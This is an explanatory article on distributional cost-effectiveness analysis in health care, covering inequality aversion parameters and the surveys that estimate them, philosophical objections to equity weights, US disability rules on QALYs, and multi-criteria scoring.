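Options in the upper right improve both total health and equity ("win-win"), and options in the lower left worsen both. Only the other two areas require a trade-off. Options in the upper left increase total health but harm equity, and those in the lower right improve equity but reduce total health. *Health Differences in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, from the Harvard research centre CHDS, gives gene therapy for sickle cell disease as an example of the lower right, because it reduces inequality but costs too much for the health it produces.

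The quadrant an option falls in depends heavily on the comparison. Compared with no screening, the targeted reminder is in the upper left because it adds 41,581 QALYs but widens the gap. Compared with standard screening, it is in the upper right because it adds 1,209 QALYs and narrows the gap. Compared with the universal reminder, it is in the lower right because it produces fewer QALYs but a narrower gap. An analyst could truthfully describe the same reminder as harmful to equity, as good for both health and equity, or as a sacrifice of health for equality.

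The horizontal axis also involves a choice. A decision maker might care about infant mortality, the gap between the richest and poorest, or an index covering the whole population, and these measures can give different results. But *Cost-effectiveness and equity impact of complex primary care interventions for disadvantaged populations* ranked English programmes similarly on relative and absolute measures, and most of the cost-effective ones also improved equity.

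### Reporting the threshold instead of choosing a weight

Many countries have no agreed inequality aversion parameter. Pandya, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results*, propose that analysts instead report the parameter value at which two options have the same EDE, which they call the threshold inequality aversion parameter. In the bowel cancer study, this threshold is about 8.

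The reader then compares the threshold with a range of plausible values. If the threshold is below the range, even a mild concern for inequality is enough to justify the more equal option. If it is above the range, the option that produces more health is preferable. If it is inside the range, the comparison does not settle the choice. With the two English estimates of 3.5 and 10.95 as the limits, the threshold for the reminder letters falls inside the range, so the choice between the letters remains unsettled.

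Pandya and colleagues compare their proposal with how economists already report cost per QALY. An analyst can calculate that a drug costs £28,000 per QALY without knowing the most a health service should pay, and leave that comparison to others. The threshold parameter likewise lets an analyst finish the analysis before anyone has agreed on a weight. Someone still has to supply the plausible range, and there is little evidence for it.

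Pandya and colleagues found that when an analysis compares three or more options, the one with the lowest threshold is not always the best. Suppose option A produces the most health, B overtakes A at an epsilon of 4, and C overtakes A at 5. If C also overtakes B at 6, C is the best choice for a society with an epsilon of 8, even though B has the lower threshold against A.

*The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* (Kulkarni, Hutton and colleagues, 2026), an American study, compared a weight-loss injection with stomach surgery by modelling Black and white patients aged 65 to 70 who had obesity and cardiovascular disease. Surgery cost about $53,700 for each QALY it added compared with the injection, well below the study's $100,000 threshold. But the figure was about $45,500 for white patients and $189,200 for Black patients,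 who tend to lose less weight after surgery and have more complications. The injection was therefore the more equal option.

The injection became the better choice overall only at an epsilon of 14.72 or more. Kulkarni and colleagues assumed a range of 0.5 to 3, so they favoured surgery. They also mention a recent survey of the American public in which the median epsilon was 12 and answers varied widely. A range based on that survey might include 14.72, in which case surgery would no longer be clearly the better choice.

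These numbers may not be directly comparable, either, because the same epsilon can imply quite different weights when the measure of health changes. The 14.72 applies to net QALYs over 25 years among older patients, whereas the 10.95 comes from an English survey about healthy years from birth.

Kulkarni and colleagues also calculated what price would change the decision. If only total health matters, the injection's starting price of $245 a month would have to fall by 44% to match surgery. With an epsilon of 3, a fall of 31% would be enough. This expresses the value of the more equal result in terms of price, which a health insurer could use when negotiating with a manufacturer.

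### How analysts use the method in practice

DCEA has no standard version. *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Eleven compared racial or ethnic groups, five used the English index of deprivation and four used household wealth. Others divided patients by how ill they were or how often they had been screened.

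Even studies that appeared to use the same categories could define them differently. Of three that divided people by region, one grouped South Korean regions by death rates alone, one linked Brazilian states to their economic conditions and health spending, and one separated urban from rural Ethiopia. A finding that a programme reduces "regional inequality" therefore means something different in each.

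Twenty studies used Atkinson's index and five used Kolm's. Some used several measures, and three used none. The parameters also varied. *Medicaid Expansion Among Nonelderly Adults and Cardiovascular Disease*, an American study of public health insurance, used an epsilon of 0.5 as a cautious starting point, while the English study of falls tested values up to 11.

Fifteen of the 28 studies tested different levels of inequality aversion, but only five tested different assumptions about who bears the opportunity cost. This is a serious gap because changing that assumption was enough to change the preferred option in the bowel cancer study. All 28 studies nevertheless scored as high quality on a general checklist for economic evaluations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist was not designed for DCEA and call for one that is.

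Twenty-four studies reported at least one win-win result, six reported a trade-off and one reported a programme that worsened both total health and equity. The counts total more than 28 because some studies examined several programmes. The programme that worsened both was an Australian scheme to prevent obesity in infancy, which cost too much for the health it produced and mainly helped better-off families. The biases that Cookson and colleagues suspected in earlier studies may have inflated the share of win-win results here too.

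A programme's design can also change where it falls on the plane. In Uganda, offering more women a single cervical cancer screening in their lifetime improved both total health and equity. Offering two or three screenings improved total health further but widened the gap between women who attended and women who never did.

A full analysis needs data on every group's health, use of care and response to treatment, which many countries don't have. Four of the 28 studies used a simpler version called aggregate DCEA. The analyst takes the average benefit from an ordinary cost-effectiveness study and divides it among social groups according to how much each uses care for the disease. This is much quicker, but it can miss differences between groups in how well the treatment works.

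Even with good data, accounting for inequality may not change many funding decisions. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* estimates how far this adjustment would move the English cost-effectiveness threshold for treatments of 1,336 diseases. With medium aversion to inequality, the threshold would rise by at least 10% for 142 diseases and fall by at least 10% for only two. Even with high aversion, it would rarely move by more than 30%. For most diseases, the adjustment would therefore matter only when a treatment's cost per QALY was close to the threshold.

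## Can a society's aversion to inequality be measured?

Most estimates of inequality aversion come from benefit trade-off surveys. Respondents choose between two public programmes, one that produces more health in total and one that does more for the worse-off group. Researchers vary the programmes' health benefits until a respondent switches, then calculate the inequality aversion parameter that would make the two programmes equally good at that point.

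### One choice, seven times

Robson and colleagues obtained the English estimates of 10.95 (Atkinson) and 0.15 (Kolm) by asking respondents to compare two health programmes. They told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Programme A would add 7 years for the rich and 3 for the poor, while Programme B would add 3 for the rich and 8 for the poor. Respondents could choose A, B or "equally good". The next six questions changed only the poor's gain under B, lowering it by one year each time, from 8 years to 2.

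Programme A always adds 10 years across the two groups, while B's total falls from 11 to 5. Someone who cares only about the total should choose B at first, call the programmes equal when B gives the poor 7 years, and choose A after that. Anyone who still chooses B beyond that point is giving up total health for the sake of equality.

Suppose a respondent still prefers B when it gives the poor 4 years, but prefers A when B gives them 3. The researchers assume that the respondent would value the two programmes equally at 3.5, and so would accept four fewer years for the rich in return for half a year more for the poor. Atkinson's formula gives both programmes the same equally distributed equivalent (EDE) only if epsilon is 10.95.

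| Gain to the poor at which B ties with A | Total years given up | Epsilon | Value of a small gain to the poor, relative to the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.86 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.43 | 3.7 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Less than 3 | More than 4 | None fits | None fits |

Near the bottom of the table, a difference of half a year moves epsilon from 10.95 to infinity. The 10.95 figure also depends on assuming that the tie falls halfway between two questions. Anyone with a finite epsilon above 7.43 would give the same seven answers, because once B gives the poor only 3 years, A is just as good for the poor and better for the rich. The survey therefore shows only that the median respondent's epsilon is above 7.43. The preferred bowel cancer reminder letter changes at an epsilon of about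 8, so these answers do not quite settle which letter that respondent would want.

The published 95% confidence interval, 10.95 to 10.95, reflects chance variation in who took part but not the coarseness of the questions. Its bounds are identical because the median stayed in the same answer category when Robson and colleagues drew 2,000 new samples from their data. The tutorial by Asaria and colleagues gives a wider interval, 9.23 to 13.54, taken from a 2015 discussion paper on the same research.

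### Considered views or quick answers?

The English respondents came from a commercial online panel. Before choosing, they watched an animated video that presented different points of view. Robson and colleagues began with 462 people and dropped 58 who finished in less time than the video lasted or who answered "equally good" throughout. Another 158 gave answers that fitted no category, for example by switching back and forth. That left 246, or 244 in the published version. More than half had a degree, compared with a quarter of the population, so the researchers reweighted the answers.

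About 82% of the final sample would give up some total health to reduce inequality. Only 3% answered exactly as someone who cares solely about total health would. That category is narrow, because such a person would be placed in the adjacent category if they picked a programme instead of declaring a tie.

The 27% whom the researchers call egalitarians are harder to interpret. They preferred B even when it gave the rich four years less than A and the poor no more. This is levelling down, which no value of epsilon can produce. Some people may sincerely hold this view. Others may have stopped reading the numbers and kept choosing the programme that sounded fairer.

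Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, tested the second explanation. They gave 1,101 Dutch adults a similar survey that checked whether they could read the graphs and understood the task. They let everyone continue and compared the results afterwards. Among low-quality responses that fitted a category, 20% always chose B and 18% always chose A. Among high-quality responses, the figures were 5% and 1%. Careless answering therefore seems to account for many of the extreme views.

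The 472 people who passed all the checks had a median epsilon of 5.36, about half the English figure. But the checks removed more than half the sample, and those removed tended to be older, poorer and less educated. The researchers reweighted by age, sex and education, but this cannot correct for other differences between people who find the task easy and people who don't, and a health service has to serve both.

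Two American surveys show how much the screening can matter. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) could classify 440 of 965 responses. Of these respondents, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time. The median epsilon was 9.1, which falls between these two large groups, in a category with only 35 people.

Among the 104 respondents who spent at least 15 minutes on the questionnaire, not counting the video, the median fell to the category for an epsilon of 4.45, the same pattern of answers as the Dutch median. This again suggests that hurried answers push the estimate up, although people who take longer may differ from others in many ways.

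The other survey, *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (2025) by Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, is the source of the American figure of 12 that Kulkarni and colleagues mention. It was limited to people who could read a bar graph and answer two practice questions correctly. The median was 12.12, 88% of classified respondents were averse to inequality, and far fewer chose A throughout. Even after screening, 37% of completed responses fitted no category. People who thought of themselves as better off had a median of 5.97. The drug company Genentech funded the work, and one of its employees helped design the survey.

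### The same answers can give different parameters

Similar surveys found medians of 3.52 in Norway, 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia. In Canada and Spain the median respondent chose to level down, so no parameter exists. Part of this spread comes from the arithmetic rather than public opinion.

The English median and the two American medians all come from the same pattern of seven answers. The parameters differ because the researchers described different starting points. Shimamoto and colleagues told people about a gap of 14 healthy years between the two groups, Robson and colleagues about a gap of 12, and Slejko and colleagues about a gap of 10.

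| Survey | Healthy years, worse-off and better-off groups | Median epsilon | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Shimamoto and colleagues | 58 and 72 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| England, Robson and colleagues | 62 and 74 | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| US, Slejko and colleagues | 59 and 69 | 12.12 | 6.7 |

The implied weights are much closer together than the parameters. Someone comparing only the parameters might conclude that the English are more averse to inequality than one group of Americans and less averse than another, but the median answers show no such difference.

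An older English survey raises a more serious doubt. Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya asked about professional and unskilled workers with life expectancies of 78 and 73. Respondents valued a gain to the unskilled workers at least 6.8 times as highly, which is close to the weight in the later survey. But because the gap was only five years, the epsilon was 28.9. With life expectancies of 62 and 74, the same epsilon would imply a weight of 166.

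People may feel that the poor should come first by a wide margin, whatever the size of the gap. Slejko and colleagues call this risk insensitivity to quantity. If it is common, no single epsilon describes public opinion, and an analyst can't safely apply a parameter estimated from one health gap to another. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the studies' methods also differed. Dolan and Tsuchiya interviewed people face to face, showed no video and used finer steps that let people express stronger aversion.

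### What changes when the groups have names

*How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 British studies. Eleven found support for reducing differences in length of life, two found none and two were inconclusive. For differences in lifetime health, which includes quality of life, eight found clear support and five had mixed results. Several groups of respondents wanted to help people who would die young but gave little or no priority to people who had lived in poor health. This is a difficulty for measuring inequality in QALYs, because a QALY lost to illness is supposed to count the same as one lost to early death.

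According to NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025), only seven of the 15 studies estimated weights. Two that described people only by their age at death found weights of 1.37 and 1.55 for helping someone who would die at 60 rather than someone who would die at 80. A third found 0.94, a slight preference for the person who would live longer. These weights are far below the 6.8 or more that Dolan and Tsuchiya found for a gap of only five years between social classes.

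The class labels may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers who used neutral descriptions also tended to ask different kinds of questions. The effect of the label is therefore mixed up with the effect of the method. A fair test has to change only the label.

The Dutch survey first asked respondents to choose between two anonymous groups, then asked the same questions about the "Richest Fifth" and "Poorest Fifth". The median epsilon was 5.36 both times. About 52% gave the same answers, 31% gave up more total health once they knew the worse-off group was poor, and 18% gave up less. Because everyone saw the anonymous version first, some people may just have repeated their answers.

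Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, separated the two concerns in another way. They asked a representative British sample of 337 people to divide resources that determined individuals' health. They randomly varied how much health the resources would produce and what participants knew about each individual's income. Participants were more averse to health inequality when poor health went with low income. Telling them that low income had caused the poor health did not, on average, increase their aversion further. This is surprising if people object to such gaps because they think poverty makes people ill.

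Measured aversion to inequality also depends on wording. McNamara and colleagues describe a study by Shehzad Ali and others that tested framing effects on 135 people. The implied weight for the poor ranged from 6.8 to infinity.

The largest change comes from letting people refuse to favour anyone. In one study in McNamara and colleagues' review, only 8% of respondents thought that a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 should have priority for treatment over a rich person with one of 85. The rest wanted to treat them equally. A benefit trade-off survey doesn't offer that answer, because each programme favours one group and "equally good" means only that the respondent doesn't mind which programme is chosen.

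The same pattern appeared in 2026 in an American survey of 1,203 adults. Cadham, Ali and colleagues, in *Developing Direct Equity Weights for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, asked people to choose between health programmes that differed in who they targeted, how ill the patients were, how much they would gain and how long they would wait. Compared with a gain to high earners unlikely to face racial or ethnic discrimination, a gain to high earners likely to face it counted 1.19 times as much, and a gain to people on low incomes unlikely to face it counted 2.30 times as much.

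The weight of 2.30 for people with low incomes alone was the highest in the study, so people with both disadvantages received no higher weight. Multiplying the weights for the two disadvantages would have given them 2.7. This supports Round and Paulden's warning about multiplying separate weights.

Cadham and colleagues found that people most preferred programmes that targeted no particular group. They also identified six groups of respondents with different priorities, including people who placed little importance on income or discrimination. They concede that more research is needed to establish whether weights reflect public opinion at all. Their figures indicate which group respondents would put first if they had to choose one, but many respondents would rather not prioritise any group.

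### Is there a true number to find?

The surveys may record numbers that people make up when a researcher asks for one, rather than a stable preference. People may have only a general sympathy for the worse off, so the number they give depends on the question. A panel of 26 members of the public convened by NICE in 2006 gives some support to this reading. Sixty per cent favoured concentrating resources on the most disadvantaged, but 83% agreed that NICE should concentrate them wherever they would have the greatest effect on the whole population. NICE concludes that the wide range of estimates leaves substantial uncertainty about what the surveys capture, which is one of its reasons for refusing to use weights.

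McNamara and colleagues interpret the spread as ordinary uncertainty. They recommend that analysts test a range of values, and that a public body set a reference level so that studies are comparable. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* follows this approach by using low, medium and high levels of aversion.

The evidence supports the second reading on whether people are averse to inequality and the first on how strongly. Most respondents in most of these surveys would accept some loss of total health for a fairer distribution, a result that holds in several countries and under strict screening. A parameter of zero therefore fits public opinion badly. But the surveys do not establish whether a gain to the poorest fifth should count two or seven times as much as a gain to the richest.

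Testing a range of values is less helpful when the range runs, as it does here, from almost no aversion to infinite aversion. It also can't settle disputes about what the survey should have asked. McNamara and colleagues note that neutral descriptions keep feelings about wealth out of a question about health, while social labels show people that the inequality is systematic and not random. Someone has to decide which kind of description the weight should be based on, because a larger sample can't settle that.

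Using the median is also a choice, because it treats the parameter as a matter for majority vote, since half of respondents would want a higher figure and half a lower one. In a country as divided as Shimamoto and colleagues' sample, large groups on both sides would object.

### Asking people on behalf of an algorithm

Computer scientists have begun to elicit similar trade-offs. In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues imagine a government programme that uses an algorithm to decide who is offered a ride to court, among people who might otherwise miss their date. Spending the same amount on each racial group may look fair, but if one group lives further from the court, its rides cost more, and equal spending can mean fewer rides overall and more people punished for not appearing.

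The researchers therefore propose asking those with a stake in the programme how they would balance equal spending against the number of people who appear in court. Their answers define an objective, and the algorithm learns which allocation of rides scores highest on it.

This avoids one weakness of the health surveys, because the preference concerns the actual decision and nobody has to apply a parameter estimated for one gap to another. But the designers still choose the wording, the labels and the people to ask, and they need a way to combine conflicting answers. The method also has to let respondents reject the trade-off altogether, as many of Cadham and colleagues' respondents did.

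Another approach is to look at decisions instead of survey answers. Asaria and colleagues suggested doing this in health, by estimating the aversion to inequality implicit in what services already fund. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues study the general problem in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024). They ask whether an algorithm can recover a policymaker's social welfare function from examples, either from scores the policymaker gives to different distributions or from choices between pairs of them. They assume that the function is a power mean:

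welfare = (Σ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is how well person i does, wᵢ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If everyone has the same weight and p is 1 − ε, the formula gives Atkinson's EDE. The method estimates the same kind of parameter as the health surveys. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples it needs grows at a manageable rate, even when the judgements contain random errors.

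The proof assumes that the policymaker has such a function. Collecting more examples averages out random errors, but not the effect of a wording change that pushes everyone's answers the same way. No power mean can reproduce the choices of the 27% in England who levelled down, because its value never falls when someone becomes better off. Given those answers, the algorithm would still return the best-fitting value of p. A single policymaker may be more consistent than a survey sample, but past decisions also reflect budgets, lobbying and habit, and the algorithm would treat all of these as views about fairness.

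## Why do some argue that fairness should stay outside the number?

Even if a health service knew exactly how averse the public is to inequality, it could still have reasons to leave that figure out of its calculations. One reason, from public finance, is the long-standing view that economists should ask only whether a programme's winners could in principle compensate its losers, and leave fairness to taxes and social security. Cookson and colleagues describe this view but reject it for health programmes. It works better for money than for health, because a government can tax a rich person to help a poor one but can't transfer ten healthy years to someone who died at 50.

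Philosophers who object to equity weights usually do so because they think much of what people mean by fairness has little to do with how health is distributed.

### Claims and lotteries

In *Good, Fairness and QALYs*, Broome (1988) thought that economists and philosophers were mostly arguing past each other, because one side pointed out what QALYs can do and the other what they can't. He separated the good a treatment does from the fairness of giving it to one person and not another.

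In Broome's theory, fairness concerns claims. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* explains a claim as a duty owed to the person herself. A hospital may have a good reason to treat a surgeon first, because she will go on to save other people, but it doesn't owe her that priority. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

Suppose two patients need the same liver, and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's. Half a liver is no use to either, so under Broome's theory, a lottery should give the patient with the stronger claim a two-thirds chance and the other a one-third chance. Maximizing a weighted sum of QALYs would always give the liver to the patient with the higher total. In a note to the 1988 paper, Broome rejects the idea that stronger claims may simply override weaker ones.

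Fairness in Broome's sense is also purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims have been treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, however small. If the two patients had equal claims, throwing the liver away would be perfectly fair. Broome therefore needs a separate concern for how much good a decision does, and he accepts that this concern can outweigh fairness.

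A defender of weights can reply that once we concede that good can outweigh fairness, somebody has to decide how much good is enough, and an equity weight makes that decision explicit. The lottery also needs numbers, and if nobody can tell whether one claim is twice or three times as strong as another, its odds are as hard to set as the weight. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that calculating the right odds is almost impossible, and conclude that fairness does not require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

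An analyst can even make a social welfare function favor lotteries by applying it to the health each patient can expect before the draw. Two similar patients with equal chances then have equal expected health, and the function gives this a higher score than choosing one of them outright. But the odds would then depend on people's health, and Broome wants them to reflect what each person is owed.

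### Counting lives instead of years

Broome's *Qalys* begins with a single patient, for whom the only question is how good each treatment would be for her. Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepts QALYs for choosing between treatments for the same patient but objects to using them to choose between patients. A patient may prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort, he argues, but it doesn't follow that a doctor should save someone else for one healthy year instead of saving her for three years of discomfort.

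Harris imagines seven people who will all die without treatment. Six would gain one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of the others. Treating George produces seven years for the price of five of the cheaper operations, while treating the other six produces six years for the price of six, so the QALY rule favours George. Harris thinks the rule gives no value to the lives of the other six, who want to go on living as much as George does.

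Williams, who had not yet proposed his fair innings weights, replied in the same issue and defended the equal-weight rule. He thought limited resources should go where they do the most good. A blog post, *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009), objects that Harris's rule would put an extra month for two 90-year-olds ahead of decades for a teenager. Harris allows that a few hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgement to the patient, so the month would count if the 90-year-olds wanted it.

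Harris's rule can itself be written as a set of weights. If each of George's seven years counts for one-seventh, saving him is worth 1 and saving the other six is worth 6. So Harris wants to count lives, and does not object to using numbers or adding them up. Weights based on lifetime health can't reproduce his rule, because they depend on how badly off a patient is, whereas his depend on how much the patient stands to gain.

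He also thinks saving lives should normally come before improving them, except when someone is in terrible pain. He cites a BBC estimate that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from anti-smoking campaigns. A defender of weights could give extra value to QALYs from life-saving treatment, but dialysis would need a weight of almost 27 to match hip replacements and almost 120 to match the campaigns. Weights that large would put dialysis first in nearly every decision, so it would be more honest to call them a priority rule.

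Some of Harris's other objections do concern distribution. He warns that maximising QALYs could systematically disadvantage an ethnic group whose members tend to have conditions that are expensive to treat. A distributional analysis can show this pattern, and an equity weight can counteract it.

Harris argues that the health budget shouldn't be treated as fixed. Courts don't reserve fair trials for defendants who are cheap to try, and he thinks a government should likewise look for life-saving money across its whole budget, including defence. A larger health budget reduces the conflict between patients but doesn't end it, because the money still has other uses. Harris admits he has no satisfactory principle for sharing out care when some patients must go without.

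### Disability and American law

The United States has written a version of Harris's "double jeopardy" objection into the law governing Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Section 1182 of the Social Security Act, *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, bars Medicare from using cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives.

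The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a wider rule in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (Federal Register, 2024). It covers organisations that receive the department's money, including hospitals and the state agencies that run Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. These organisations may not deny people a service or give them unequal access to it by using a measure that places a lower value on extending someone's life because they have a disability.

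The rule still lets researchers use QALYs. If a study reports several possible prices for a drug, a state agency can use one from a method that doesn't discount disabled people's extra years of life, even if other prices in the study come from QALYs.

HHS also declined to prohibit measures that discount quality of life. Disabled people often benefit when a measure counts improvements in quality of life. A method that counted only years of life would give no value to a treatment that relieved pain without extending life. Some commenters defended QALYs on this ground, arguing that a measure can't discriminate against disabled people if it values their treatments more highly than the alternative does.

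HHS disagreed. In a hypothetical case, a drug raises a disabled patient's quality of life from 0.4 to 0.6 for ten years, which is worth 2 QALYs, and then gives five more years at 0.6, worth 3. Another patient gains five years in full health. Both gain 5 QALYs, but the disabled patient's five extra years count as only 3 QALYs, and under the rule an agency can't use the gain in quality to excuse that discount. HHS also rejected the defence that QALYs are "only one step" in a decision.

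A defender of weights could multiply the disabled patient's extra years by 1.67, so that five years at a quality weight of 0.6 count as five full years. This would arguably comply, because it removes the discount instead of compensating for it elsewhere. It would also have the same effect as Nord's suggestion to count every extra year as a full one. The weight would then only apply a rule that everyone's extra years are equal, without any balancing.

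In September 2026, a federal court in *Texas v. Kennedy* removed the parts of the 2024 rule that concerned disabled people's right to live in the community. The ruling applies in every state, according to the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026). *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (DREDF, 2026), a joint statement, says the rest of the rule remains in place, so the section on valuing life should still be in force. That section may not be secure, because the Justice Department declined to defend the community provisions (NPR, *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities*, 2026).

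A bill introduced in June 2025 would go further. According to the tracker Congress Docket (2025), it would stop all federal health programmes, and state programmes with federal funding, from using prices based on QALYs. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

QALYs could also return indirectly, through foreign drug prices. ISPOR's *When Worlds Converge* describes two schemes, proposed in December 2025, that would require rebates on some Medicare drugs if their prices exceeded those in comparable countries. The USC Schaeffer Center's *GUARD Model Comment Letter* (2026) objects that many of these countries use QALYs. Tying rebates to their prices could therefore bring a judgement about disabled people's lives into a system that prohibits making that judgement directly.

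### A fair process instead of a formula

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, began from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to set priorities in health care. Some would give the sickest patients priority even when treatment does them little good, and others would spend the money where it achieves the most. Daniels and Sabin doubted that any agreed principle could settle such disputes in enough detail to guide decisions. In the late 1990s, while studying how American health insurers decide what to cover, they proposed that a decision's legitimacy should depend on how an organisation reaches it. Their approach, which they called "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions.

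The publicity condition requires the organisation to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The relevance condition requires those reasons to be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting different needs with limited money. The appeals condition lets people challenge a decision and requires the organisation to reconsider it when new evidence or arguments appear. The enforcement condition requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that the organisation meets the other three.

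Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a cancer drug. It could explain that the same money would do far more for other patients, and critics could accept that reason as relevant even if they thought it mistaken. The insurer couldn't justify the refusal by saying that these patients were too few to cause trouble. If a new trial showed a larger benefit, patients could demand that the insurer reconsider.

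This approach raises a problem for weights that come from surveys. Williams proposed adopting the median person's aversion to inequality, but a median only summarizes what people prefer, so a patient who loses out gets no reason for the decision except that other people wanted it.

Defenders of weights reply that the four conditions identify acceptable reasons but don't establish which should take priority. One committee could favour severe illness and another cheap prevention, and both could satisfy every condition while treating identical patients differently. Round and Paulden go further and argue, citing earlier work, that weighing equity in a committee discussion is so complex that it is nearly impossible to do transparently.

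They overstate the difficulty, since a committee can publish a clear reason without putting a number on it. But the need for publicity is still some reason to use numbers, because a patient can challenge a published weight of 2 more easily than a statement that the committee "took severity into account". The four conditions permit an organisation to use weights if it publishes them, gives reasons for them and allows appeals. The argument from procedure therefore counts only against weights that nobody can question.

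### The weights a committee doesn't see

Early critics also complained that a formula conceals the judgements inside it. Smith (1987), in *Qualms about QALYs*, argued that sharing out resources is essentially political, and that an algorithm obscures that some people are judging the value of other people's lives. Grimley Evans, in *Medicine in Society*, remarked that politicians are attracted to formulae that appear to turn difficult political questions into technical ones.

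The usual reply is that a committee uses weights even if it refuses to write them down. Suppose a health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, and its committee approves a drug for a severe lung disease at £50,000 per QALY solely because the patients are so ill. The committee has then given their QALYs a weight of at least 2.5. The next year it rejects another drug for the same patients at £36,000 per QALY, which implies a weight below 1.8.

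No single weight is consistent with both decisions. The inconsistency also harms the patients the committee wanted to help, because £1 million buys them 20 QALYs through the approved drug but would have bought about 28 through the rejected one. The committee would have noticed the inconsistency if it had calculated the weights.

Round and Paulden report that British decision makers have in practice given different weights to treatments for cancer, for very rare diseases and for people near the end of life, and to childhood vaccines, without any accepted system. They criticise such weighting as opaque and likely to be inconsistent. Once someone calculates an implied weight, others can check it, as with the weight of about 2.5 implied by NICE's end-of-life rule. Of seven studies that asked whether the public places extra value on treatment at the end of life, five found little or no evidence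 that it does. Only one estimated a weight, at 1.41. That weight would raise a £20,000 threshold to £28,200 per QALY, which was already within NICE's normal range.

The reply has limits, because an approval or rejection shows only that a weight lies above or below some value. The calculation also treats every influence on a decision as a view about fairness. The lung committee may have rejected the second drug because its trial was badly run, in which case its decisions were consistent and the weight of 1.8 doesn't reflect its view of fairness. An implied weight is a good reason to ask a committee for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the committee holds the corresponding view.

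A consistently applied weight can also be wrong. A committee that applied a weight of 2.5 to every end-of-life treatment would be consistent but, judging by the one survey estimate, much too generous every time.

### Scoring several criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a middle position. A committee lists the criteria it cares about, scores each option on all of them, weights them by importance, and usually adds up the weighted scores. Supporters like that the criteria stay visible and that a committee can include concerns QALYs leave out, such as dignity or the burden on families.

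Suppose a committee compares two programmes that cost the same. Programme A produces 100 QALYs, mostly for people who are already healthy. Programme B produces 70, mostly for people in deprived areas. The committee gives each programme one point per QALY for health and a fairness score from 0 to 100.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Health score | 100 | 70 |
| Fairness score | 20 | 80 |
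| Total if health counts for 70% and fairness for 30% | 76 | 73 |
| Total if health counts for 60% and fairness for 40% | 68 | 74 |

B wins if fairness counts for more than a third of the total. The percentages also imply an equity weight. When fairness counts for 40%, each QALY adds 0.6 points to a programme's total, and B's 60-point lead on fairness adds 24, as much as 40 QALYs would. B would tie with A even if it produced only 60 QALYs, so the committee values a QALY from B at 1.67 times a QALY from A.

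Adding the scores can also change this weight without anyone noticing. If both programmes were half the size but kept their fairness scores, B's lead on fairness would still be worth 40 QALYs. B would then need only 10 QALYs to match A's 50, and the implied weight would rise from 1.67 to 5. Scoring health on a scale that ran to 200 QALYs instead of 100 would have the same effect. An ordinary equity weight avoids this because it multiplies the QALYs, so the advantage it gives shrinks with the programme.

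Some committees discuss the scores in the table without adding them up. This keeps the reasons visible, but the committee still has to choose A or B. If it chooses B, it has decided that B's advantage in fairness is worth at least 30 QALYs.

### Three claims that people run together

People who want to keep fairness outside the number may mean that it is impossible to quantify, that it should not be added to other benefits, or that decision-makers should not have to follow a fixed weight. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

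The claim that fairness can't be quantified is too sweeping, because analysts can measure the gap in healthy life between rich and poor, and Harris's own principle relies on counting. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood's argument about the strength of claims is more persuasive, because it is hard to see what anyone would measure. The surveys of inequality aversion fall somewhere between, since they produce numbers that depend heavily on the questions asked.

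People can measure an unfairness exactly and still refuse to trade it against anything. In the invented case of the disabled patient, five years have plainly been counted as three, and HHS's position is that no benefit elsewhere in the calculation makes this acceptable. A prohibition can express that position, but a finite weight can't, because a large enough gain will outweigh it. However, a prohibition applies no matter how much health is lost as a result, so it suits wrongs such as discrimination better than inequalities that a health service can only reduce by degrees.

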